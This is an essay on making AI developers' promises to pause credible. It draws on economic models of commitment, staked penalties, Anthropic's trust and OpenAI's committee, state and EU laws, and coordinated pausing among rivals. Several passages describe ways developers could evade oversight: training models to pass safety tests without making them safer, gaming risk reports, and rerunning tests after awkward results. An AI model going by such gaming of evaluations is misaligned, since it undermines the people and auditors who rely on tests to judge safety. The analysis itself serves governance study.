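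The philosopher David Gauthier suggested instead that whoever forms the intention is thereby committed to drinking. Edward McClennen defended a general version of this idea, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that looks best in advance and carries it out because she adopted it, even though she would choose differently if deciding afresh. McClennen argued that she does better by her own standards. She gets the million dollars and a day of illness, while people who decide afresh get nothing or have to spend money to force themselves to drink. In the example, a resolute developer that others recognise as resolute can expect 5, and an ordinary one gets 0.

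The standard objection is that this shows only that being resolute is useful, not that drinking makes sense. By the afternoon she already has the money, and drinking gains her nothing. A defender can answer that if she were someone who reasoned this way in the afternoon, she would never have received the money. That is true, but it concerns last night, and she has to decide what to do now. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a model to find the best course of action and concluded that the model's recommendation was irrational.

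The objection is weaker when resolve is used to overcome impatience. The managers who planned a pause with a loss of 10 and a later gain of 14 would be glad afterwards that they had gone through with it, but the developer in the main example would not, because it would have had the 7 either way. Resolve is therefore easiest to defend when the pause is in the company's own long-term interest.

A further practical weakness is that outsiders cannot see resolve. A developer that would pause but is not believed can expect −2, the worst result in the earlier table. Resolve also depends on particular people, who may leave or lose a vote.

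### Reputation

A developer that breaks its promise may find that nobody believes the next one. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out when this fear is enough to keep a government honest. Their government can stimulate the economy by creating more inflation than people expect. It bears a cost in each period of

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

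where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from surprise. A government that decides afresh every period chooses π = b/a. People see this coming, so there is no surprise, and the government bears a cost of b²/2a for nothing. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, its cost would be 0. But once people expect zero, it can lower its cost by b²/2a by surprising them. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation.

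In their model, people who have been deceived expect b/a for one period and then trust the government again. That period of distrust costs the government b²/2a, but it comes later, so the government counts it at only a fraction q of its value. The loss is always smaller than the temptation, and a promise of zero inflation isn't believable. The most ambitious promise that the government will keep is the one at which the temptation and the loss are equal:

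π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q).

If b/a is 10%, a patient government with q = 0.9 can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.5%, but one with q = 0.5 can go no lower than about 3.3%. So reputation can support a promise, though often a weaker one than the government would like. Similarly, a developer's reputation might be enough to make a short pause credible but not a long one.

Suppose the developer in the example faces the same problem with every new generation of models. Each generation is worth 5 on average if others trust the developer and it keeps its promises, and 0 if they don't trust it. Breaking the promise at the threshold saves 4 now and loses 5 in the next generation, so the developer pauses if 5q is at least 4, which requires q to be at least 0.8. If distrust lasted forever, the loss would be 5q/(1 − q), and a q of about 0.44 would be enough.

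Reputation can hold a developer to its promise only if there is a next generation of models. Barro and Gordon note that a chance of the game ending acts like greater impatience. If a developer discounts the next generation to 0.95 of its value and distrust lasts one generation, it will break its promise once it sees more than about a 16% chance that the present model settles the race. Even permanent distrust fails to deter it if that chance is above about 53% in each generation. Developers promise pauses mainly for extremely powerful models, and reputation may matter least after those are built. Anthropic's remaining threshold for a "highly capable" model is supposed to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, which is close to the worst case for relying on reputation.

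If everyone knows which generation will be the last, the promise fails from the start. Nobody can punish the developer after the last generation, so it will break its promise in that generation. Others expect this and won't trust it then, whatever it does earlier, so it also has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in the generation before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first.

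An executive who expects to leave has less reason to protect the company's reputation for keeping its promises, even if the company will still need that reputation after she goes. The company can give her a stake in what happens after she leaves by paying her in shares that she can't sell for several years. This helps only if breaking a promise lowers the share price, and it may not, because investors may be pleased that the product wasn't delayed.

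Outsiders also have to recognise a broken promise. Barro and Gordon consider a public that can't fully separate a government's choices from bad luck, and so sometimes punishes a government that did nothing wrong. The harshest punishment is then probably no longer the best. A developer that drops a faulty test can look just like one that is making excuses, and a policy of permanent distrust would punish both. The theory also doesn't predict how long distrust will last. Barro and Gordon found a range of possible outcomes and had no satisfactory way to tell which would occur. If outsiders never took promises to pause seriously, a developer would have no trust to lose.

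### Money at stake

One reader of Somers's post suggested a simpler solution to the toxin puzzle. The woman should sign a contract to give a million dollars to a charity she dislikes if she doesn't drink the toxin. She would then have a reason to drink it in the afternoon, and could easily intend to do so the night before.

A developer could stake money in the same way. If continuing past the threshold means forfeiting 5, continuing is worth −5 and pausing is worth −4, so the developer pauses and keeps its stake. The penalty has to exceed the net loss from pausing when the threshold is reached, which may no longer be 4. If a rival's progress has raised the cost of pausing from 10 to 20, the net loss is 14, and the developer will forfeit any smaller stake to avoid pausing.

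Economists have tested devices like this on people. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe a savings account they designed with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, savings in the group that received the offer had grown 81 percentage points more than in a control group.

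That figure overstates the account's benefit. Bank staff had visited a third group just to encourage saving, and the average gain over that group was small enough to be chance, although clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by at least a fifth. The lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and half the locked accounts still held only the opening deposit.

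A developer could copy the savings lock by renting out the computing capacity it would need for its next training run, which would make it hard to break its promise quickly. But Ashraf and colleagues point out that a saver with a target amount could borrow the missing sum from a friend for five minutes and withdraw everything, though they found no sign that anyone did. A developer with billions of dollars could similarly try to rent chips from someone else.

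Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a contract with a real penalty. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the deposits of those who failed to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed it. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

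The researchers gave everyone a surprise test a year after the offer, when money was no longer at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9% to 15% had quit. That is an improvement of more than a third, even though few people signed. But 66% of the signers failed to quit.

The signers who failed had deposited about 280 pesos on average, and those who succeeded about 1,080. The difference could mean that larger stakes worked better or that more determined people deposited more. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the bank employees who visited many of the signers to collect deposits. Karlan was also president of a company that offers commitment contracts online.

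The clearest warning comes from a third trial in the Philippines, in which savers chose their own penalty. According to Hofmann's blog post *When Commitment Fails*, clients agreed to make regular deposits, and if they fell three or more behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty. John's 2018 paper of the same name reports that 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control.

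The developer in the example would make the same mistake if it staked 3. At the threshold it would rather pay 3 than pause and lose 4, so it would continue. Others could predict this and would withhold the 7. With an even chance of reaching the threshold, the developer's expected loss would be 1.5, which is worse than making no promise. With a stake of 5, it would pause at the threshold and others would provide the 7, so its expected gain would be 5. A penalty too small to make the developer pause therefore leaves it worse off, and it has to guess in advance how large the penalty must be.

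An AI company would have to stake a very large sum to bind itself to a pause. If a company with yearly sales of $60 billion staked a fifth of one month's sales, the same share of income that the smokers staked, it would put up $1 billion, or about six days' sales. The company would rather forfeit that sum than accept a pause that cost more.

### Who holds the stake

Someone has to hold the deposit and decide whether the developer has earned it back. Even in the smoking test, a few strips turned blue, a colour that wasn't on the scale, probably because of a tuberculosis medicine. The researchers counted these as failures, but the bank returned the deposit of the one signer whose strip turned blue. A bank holding an AI company's deposit would face ambiguous results far more often and would probably hope for the company's other business, so an independent judge would be better placed to decide.

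How well a stake deters a developer also depends on who gets the money if it is forfeited. If the money goes to a cause the developer supports, such as safety research, the developer loses less than it pays. A company that values each dollar of such a gift at 50 cents would have to stake twice as much to deter itself. If the money goes to a rival, the developer will mind losing it and the rival will watch closely for violations, but the rival will also claim violations that did not happen.

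Whoever is due to receive the stake can undermine the commitment by agreeing to cancel the contract for a smaller payment. Suppose the developer has staked 5 and reaches the threshold. Without a deal it will pause, because losing 4 is better than losing 5, and the recipient will get nothing. If the developer instead pays the recipient 2 to cancel, it loses 2 rather than 4, the recipient gains 2, and the work continues. The people whom the pause would have protected have no say in the deal. Anyone who foresees it won't expect a pause, so the stake will no longer earn the developer the 7.

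The recipient could be a body whose charter forbids it to settle, or the claim could belong to thousands of people who would all have to agree. Either arrangement makes a deal difficult, even when the original planner would also have wanted the developer released.

### Exceptions that cost something to use

Governments that promise to fix the value of their currency face a similar difficulty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, write that policymakers lose more by breaking a stronger commitment, and that this is a key reason why they avoid strong ones. A developer might likewise refuse any pause plan that left it no way out.

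The Philippine savings bank let clients withdraw early if they proved a medical emergency with a hospital bill, a death in the family with a death certificate, or a move away with a document from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. They barely weakened the commitment, because a client who merely wanted the money couldn't easily produce the paperwork.

A developer that wants an exception for dangerous rivals has no equivalent of a hospital bill to prove that the exception applies. It judges for itself whether a rival is reckless enough, and it will be tempted to decide that it is. An alternative is to let the developer use the exception whenever it likes but impose a penalty each time.

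The political scientist Susanne Lohmann used a model of central banking to show how a commitment can hold in ordinary times and still give way in an emergency. A politician who is tempted by inflation appoints a central banker who dislikes it more than she does, and she incurs a penalty if she dismisses him. In ordinary times dismissing him isn't worth the penalty, so he keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock it would be, and because he knows this, he gives way to her. The public can count on low inflation most of the time, and the economy still gets help when it most needs it. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* extends the idea to institutions in general, where the penalty for departing from a commitment comes from an audience.

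The same can be done with the pause plan. Suppose pausing is worth −4, as before, in four out of five cases in which a model reaches the threshold. In the fifth, a reckless rival is about to overtake the developer, and pausing is worth −28. Suppose also that others reward the developer in proportion to how often they expect it to pause, so a plan it would keep in four out of five cases earns it 5.6 instead of 7.

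| Price of using the exception | Ordinary case | Reckless rival | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full discretion) | Continues | Continues | 0 |
| 3 | Continues and pays | Continues and pays | −1.5 |
| 8 | Pauses | Continues and pays | 3.2 |
| No exception (rigid rule) | Pauses | Pauses | 2.6 |

With a price of 8, the developer pauses in the ordinary case, where pausing loses only 4, and pays to continue in the emergency, where pausing would lose 28. Any price between 4 and 28 has this effect, and nobody has to check the developer's account of its rival. The plan is worth 5.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × −4 + 0.2 × −8) = 3.2 in advance, more than either discretion or the rigid rule.

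This holds only if the emergency is bad enough. If pausing beside a reckless rival were worth −20, the rigid rule would be worth 3.4 and would be better, because the exception would lose more through reduced trust than it saved in the emergency.

An exception can also help create the emergency it covers. If people expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate under pressure, they sell the currency, increasing the pressure until the government does. This can be much worse than fixing the rate permanently. Similarly, if rivals expect a developer to use its exception as soon as the race gets close, they have less reason to slow down, and their speed then gives the developer an excuse to use it.

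In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR suggested an exception of this sort for the first frontier safety frameworks. A developer could keep scaling if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, itself included, and tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was "no longer safe". METR wanted the developer to be clear that the catastrophic risks were immediate and came from its own systems as well as other people's.

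A developer that goes ahead instead of pausing must make an admission that could lead engineers to resign or regulators to act, and that anyone harmed later could cite in court. This is in one respect a better deterrent than a fixed fee, because its strength depends on the developer's motive. A developer that only wants to sell its next product loses much more by alarming governments than one that really fears a reckless rival and wants governments to step in.

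But how much the admission hurts the company depends on how its audience reacts. METR's list includes neither the public nor customers, although a statement to all employees would probably leak. A government that cares more about competitiveness than about the risk might read the admission and do nothing. Executives who have warned of catastrophe for years could present it as nothing new. The developer also decides for itself whether it has exhausted the alternatives.

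A developer can also avoid the admission by changing its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 without using its exception for rivals. A penalty for using an exception deters a developer only if the penalty for amending the policy is at least as large. A company could require the same admission for any amendment that weakens a promise to pause, and make such amendments wait six months before taking effect, so that it couldn't delete a promise on the day the promise applied. Its board could repeal these rules too, unless someone outside the company had to agree.

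## Handing the decision or its enforcement to a third party

A company's board can repeal any rule it made alone, so a firmer commitment needs an outsider who must agree to any repeal. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff asked what kind of outsider a government should choose when it can't trust itself to keep inflation low.

In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that can't bind itself ends up with inflation of b/a, where a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from surprise inflation. Rogoff proposed handing the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If she gives the harm twice the weight, expected and actual inflation both fall by half, to b/(2a).

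The drawback is that after an unexpected event, such as a jump in oil prices, the banker accepts less extra inflation to save jobs than the public would, so more people lose their jobs than the public would have chosen. Rogoff showed that the best appointee cares more about inflation than the public does, but not overwhelmingly more. A slight extra dislike of inflation lowers expected inflation a good deal and barely distorts her response to shocks. Each further increase lowers inflation by less and distorts her response more.

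The developer in the numerical example could hand the pause decision to an outsider who gives safety extra weight. As with the priced exception, full trust is worth 7, there is an even chance that a model reaches the threshold, and others reward the developer in proportion to how often they expect a pause. Pausing ordinarily means a loss of 10 and a safety gain of 6. In one case out of five, a reckless rival is about to overtake the developer, and the loss rises to 34 for the same safety gain.

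If the outsider pauses only in the ordinary case, the developer gets four fifths of the 7, so the plan is worth 5.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (6 − 10) = 4 in advance. If the outsider always pauses, the plan is worth 7 + 0.5 × (0.8 × (6 − 10) + 0.2 × (6 − 34)) = 2.6.

| How much the outsider values safety | Ordinary case | Reckless rival | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the developer does | Continues | Continues | 0 |
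| Twice as much | Pauses | Continues | 4 |
| Six times as much | Pauses | Pauses | 2.6 |

An outsider who agrees with the developer adds nothing, and one who always insists on a pause is no better than a rigid rule. An outsider whose preferences lie between these two does better than the priced exception, which was worth 3.2, because nobody has to pay when she lets the work continue. She makes the right choice every time only because the table has just two cases. In practice, she would sometimes insist on a pause that the original planner, knowing the facts, would have given up.

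She also has to be hard to dismiss. At the threshold the developer would be better off by 4 if it replaced her with someone more agreeable, so she is useful only if replacing her carries a penalty greater than 4. She also needs the developer to tell her when a model has reached the threshold, and she needs the power to do more than give advice.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the AI body most like Rogoff's banker. It has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic explains that its legal form, the public benefit corporation, allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public. The trust was supposed to provide that accountability by choosing directors.

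The trust receives a fair amount of information, including the risk reports that need its approval. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) writes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust's power to stop anything is indirect. Withholding approval of a risk report would at least embarrass the company, but the approval requirement comes from a policy that the board can amend after consulting the trust. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then overrule or replace him.

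Even the trust's control of the board is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public share sale, states that the trust can elect a majority of the directors. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses only three of the seven alone. It nominates a fourth, but the company can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee.

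The trust has not always used the power it had. Before the share sale, it could fill four of the seven board seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break ties. During those months, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins and paused some of its training.

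The trustees already lean toward caution because they own no shares and would lose no money in a pause. It's less clear that they would recognise when to insist on one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

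A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can amend the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and even remove its powers, without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes this as "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority grows over time because the lawyers expected the need for commitment to increase as the technology became more powerful. The rising threshold is a sensible answer to time inconsistency, since the temptation to overrule the trust should grow too.

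The share sale partly undid this arrangement. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of the filing left control with the trust. A later draft gave the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on all matters put to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The founders may well care more about catastrophe than outside investors do, and the special share protects them from those investors. But the founders include the executives whom the trust would have to restrain if a threshold were reached.

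### OpenAI's committee and the embedded evaluators

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. An agreement that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025 lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model is below the company's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. It can examine the safety practices behind both development and deployment, but the only halting power the agreement names is over releases. This makes it harder for the committee to stop a model that stays inside the company while it improves, as Astra did in August 2026.

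The foundation's board chooses the committee. At the time of the agreement, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although the committee's chair did not. Those directors would have to answer for the costs of any release they blocked. But OpenAI can't rewrite the arrangement on its own, as Anthropic can rewrite its policy, because it made the promises to two public officials. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if its structure kept its shares from selling at a good price. That would be a public request to elected officials, which is at least harder than a board vote.

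Embedded evaluators are independent testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. They should be able to see things that neither the trust nor the committee would hear about, such as someone rerunning a test after an awkward result. But the companies have not promised them a veto, and a company that hosts them voluntarily can end the arrangement.

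Evaluators have also had less access than promised. Mowshowitz credits the companies for letting evaluators in but writes that they have not given them full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who sees most things is still useful, but she may not know what she is missing, and a company under pressure has some choice about what to leave out.

### What the laws enforce

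A law could provide a third party that the company doesn't choose and can't dismiss. But existing laws mostly enforce promises that the companies wrote themselves. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB-53 requires each large developer to follow its own published framework but sets no threshold at which work must stop. If a company promises to pause at some level of capability and doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty, but without such a promise there is no pause to enforce. A company may also change its promise, although *Silent Revision* notes that it must publish the new text and its justification within thirty days. Outsiders may therefore learn the reason some weeks after the change, and the law gives nobody the power to refuse it.

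The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about nine minutes of sales for a company that sells $60 billion a year. It would hardly matter to a developer that stood to lose 4 by pausing, though a public finding that the developer had broken the law would hurt it more than the fine.

The document that the law enforces may not be a company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary. The compliance document has a detailed changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the hosting portal, so readers can't check the changes the company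 reports.

The European rules go furthest. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must send each update to their framework to the European Commission's AI Office. They also commit to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is close to a legal conditional pause plan, although each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

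Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% is $1.8 billion, or about eleven days' sales, which is enough to outweigh the cost of a short pause. But the Commission's remedies apply to models on the European market, so a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could go on training its successor in California.

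New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 set a state threshold, though a vague one, by prohibiting developers from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with the governor, the legislature gave up this threshold before any model had reached it. The negotiated version follows California's approach of having developers publish a framework, but sets a shorter deadline than California's, 72 hours, for reporting serious incidents. New York, like California, will therefore enforce what each company has written.

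### The accord and Amodei's proposals

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is structured like a delegation, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each company remains free to dismiss those it delegates to.

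Amodei welcomed the accord and argued that it wasn't enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his reason, which is that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could put the public in danger. On November 30 he proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Developers assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
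- Government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block those that fail.
- Embedded evaluators get access like an employee's.
- Developers wait before using a powerful new model to build its successors, which is a kind of speed limit.
- The government can block training or deployment if capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not improved to match.

The last of these is a conditional pause plan written into law. Amodei rejects a pause in the same essay, but he evidently means a general halt, not a stop triggered by a failed safeguard. His proposal goes further than Anthropic's current policy, under which a model that could help design a new biological weapon triggers no delay. The proposed law might delay such a model, depending on where Congress drew the limits.

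A law could also reduce what the developer loses by pausing. Part of that loss of 10 is ground lost to rivals. If 5 of it were ground lost to American rivals, and the law stopped them at the same threshold, the developer would lose 5 by pausing and gain 6, so it would want to pause.

Anthropic had already moved in this direction in June 2026, when it proposed what The Decoder describes as inspection modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly. Outside testers would check for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and an agency could block or withdraw a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this with a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block deployment. OpenAI's evaluator therefore resembles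 the embedded evaluators, and only Anthropic's agency resembles Rogoff's central banker.

The limits on a government's power to block models matter as much as the power itself. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft. The draft would allow the government to block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. They describe the harm well enough, but an agency also needs a test that shows in advance whether a model could cause it, and developers have had great trouble producing one.

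Hardly any testers exist yet, either. GovAI reports that in February Anthropic thought broader outside review of its risk reports was infeasible because no well-established organisations did that work. The Institute for Security and Technology judged that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs, including threshold definitions and assessors, had still to be built, much of it by policymakers. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts that testing and auditing would constrain developers. He can't see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game.

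Congress had shown little enthusiasm by early December. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought the proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

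### Who writes the rules

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) attributes this charge to Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He adds that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let the existing leaders write the terms and shut out everyone else.

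The second complaint is weaker than it looks, at least for these proposals. A rule that applies only to the most capable models costs the leaders money but doesn't affect a small video company. It would hurt a newcomer about to catch up, which would have to pay for the tests from a smaller income. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the tests.

Capture is more likely to produce a rule that is too lenient. The leading developers know the most about the tests, they helped draft the proposals, and the laws in force consist largely of their own words. An agency that relies on a developer for its data and experts could come to accept the developer's judgement, much as NASA's review panels accepted the engineers' view of the O-rings. It would then weigh safety about as heavily as the developer does, so involving it would add nothing to the pause plan.

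Le Pogam's first complaint still applies, because an official who is strict enough to be useful and hard to remove will sometimes be wrong, and the companies will be stuck with her. Anthropic partly concedes this point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for authority "with teeth" but also warns against overly broad regulatory power.

### The government's own temptation

The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that appointing a conservative central banker only moves time inconsistency, because the government that appointed her still has a reason to override her later. A government that promises to block dangerous models has the same problem as the one that promised never to build a dam. By the time a model fails its test, the developer will have built data centres, sold shares and hired thousands of people, and foreign rivals may be close behind. Blocking the model would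 then hurt the country as well as the company, so the government may let it through.

Expectations matter a great deal when the government enforces a pause. It was hard to show that anyone had changed their plans because a developer promised to pause, but a developer certainly plans around what it expects the government to do. If it expects a waiver, it has less reason to finish its safeguards before the test, and it reaches the threshold with a model that is unsafe and too valuable to stop.

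In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years, and allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to grant one extra year. The agency refused to grant it in 1972. The carmakers sued, a federal appeals court found the refusal poorly justified, and the agency granted the extension in 1973. Congress postponed the standards again in 1974 and 1977. The threat of enforcement still had some effect, because the interim limits that the agency imposed were strict enough to put catalytic converters on most new American cars from 1975.

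Governments already face pressure to retreat from AI rules, even before a pause rule exists. InfoCom reports that Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for milder regulation. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead over China. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. A government with a two-year lead gives up less by enforcing its rule than one with a six-month lead, so a longer lead makes the promise easier to keep for as long as it lasts.

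A promise is also harder to break when it is written into a statute rather than an executive order or an accord, because repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress and usually some months. Kydland and Prescott suggested in 1977 that Congress might pass economic rules that took effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment. The same delay on any amendment that weakened an AI threshold would stop a government from rewriting the rule to suit the model it was currently considering. A statute is no help if it contains a broad power to waive the rule, because a single official then faces the full temptation to set it aside.

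Independence protects an agency from the politicians in office, just as it protects Rogoff's central banker. The agency's head needs a fixed term and some protection from dismissal, and the agency needs funding that the government can't cut off in a dispute. Without these protections, the head will enforce the rule about as firmly as the president wants.

Courts help when people outside the government can sue. In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalties under SB-53, so the state can waive its rule by not suing. Amodei wants companies to remain liable to the people they harm even if they have obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees that this liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. A judge who awards damages isn't responsible for protecting a lead over China. But she acts after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Courts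 can also loosen a rule, as the carmakers' case shows.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave the states free to go further. A developer would then need several governments to give way at once, and California and the European Union have less to lose than the federal government if an American company slows down. Congress could remove this protection by barring the states from making their own rules, as some members tried to do in 2025.

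## Agreements to pause between rivals

A federal law could hold every American developer to the same threshold, but it would not bind Chinese developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and that the same is true of countries.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives an example with two countries, A and B, that can each pause or continue. Each values its survival at 1 and control over a world with powerful AI at 4, which they split evenly if both make the same choice. Continuing lowers a country's value by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything they value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do. If both pause, each country's expected value is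 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives A's value first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A continues | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both continue and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Suppose A makes a binding promise to pause whatever happens, and B believes it. B gets 2.5 by pausing or 3.2 by continuing, so B continues and A ends up with 0.6. A would have been better off if B had not believed the promise. If A instead promises to pause only as long as B does, B gets 2.5 by pausing or 1.0 by continuing, so B pauses.

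This works only if A can see what B is doing, because a country that continued in secret could still get 3.2. A also has to keep its own promise. Once B has paused, A could get 3.2 by continuing, and it will hold back only if it expects B to find out and resume. Two conditional promises can also leave both countries waiting for the other to go first. Anthropic's promise to delay if every competitor can show that its own risks are contained has this weakness, because a single competitor that doesn't show this releases Anthropic from the promise. Rivals that all made the same promise could end up waiting for one another.

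### Coordinated pausing

An agreement can solve the problem of who goes first by fixing in advance what makes everybody stop. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed one for AI developers, with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
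3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

A plan that one company makes alone doesn't require its rivals to pause. If rivals agree to pause together, each loses less by pausing, as it would under a federal law. But each may also have to pause because another developer's model failed a test. Alaga and Schuett expect this to encourage developers to share safety research. It could equally encourage them to agree on easy tests.

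Alaga and Schuett describe four ways for AI developers to coordinate pauses. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, or all hire the same auditor and obey its instructions to stop and restart. A government could also require the pauses by law. Alaga and Schuett want a law eventually, but they found the shared auditor particularly promising because companies might accept it.

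Antitrust law is the most immediate obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break European and American rules against restricting competition, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company make its own agreement with an auditor, so that the companies make no agreement with each other. In September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His claim is more plausible for a company's own safeguards than for a joint decision to delay new models.

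A developer that has signed a contract to pause could still continue development and pay the penalty, because courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett suggest deterring this with large penalties tied to revenue.

Developers could also manipulate the scheme by training a model to pass the tests without making it safer, though auditors can make this harder by keeping some test questions secret. A company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back if it is ahead, or to catch up if it is behind. Alaga and Schuett hope that open testing and protection for whistleblowers would deter this. They also warn that if developers keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, capability could jump when they return to large ones.

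Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme covers only the developers who join. They thought the worry about China was overblown, partly because they didn't expect American companies to pause for long enough to let Chinese ones catch up. That is a fair answer for a pause of a few weeks, but for a longer one it matters how quickly a rival can close the gap.

### How long an agreement is worth keeping

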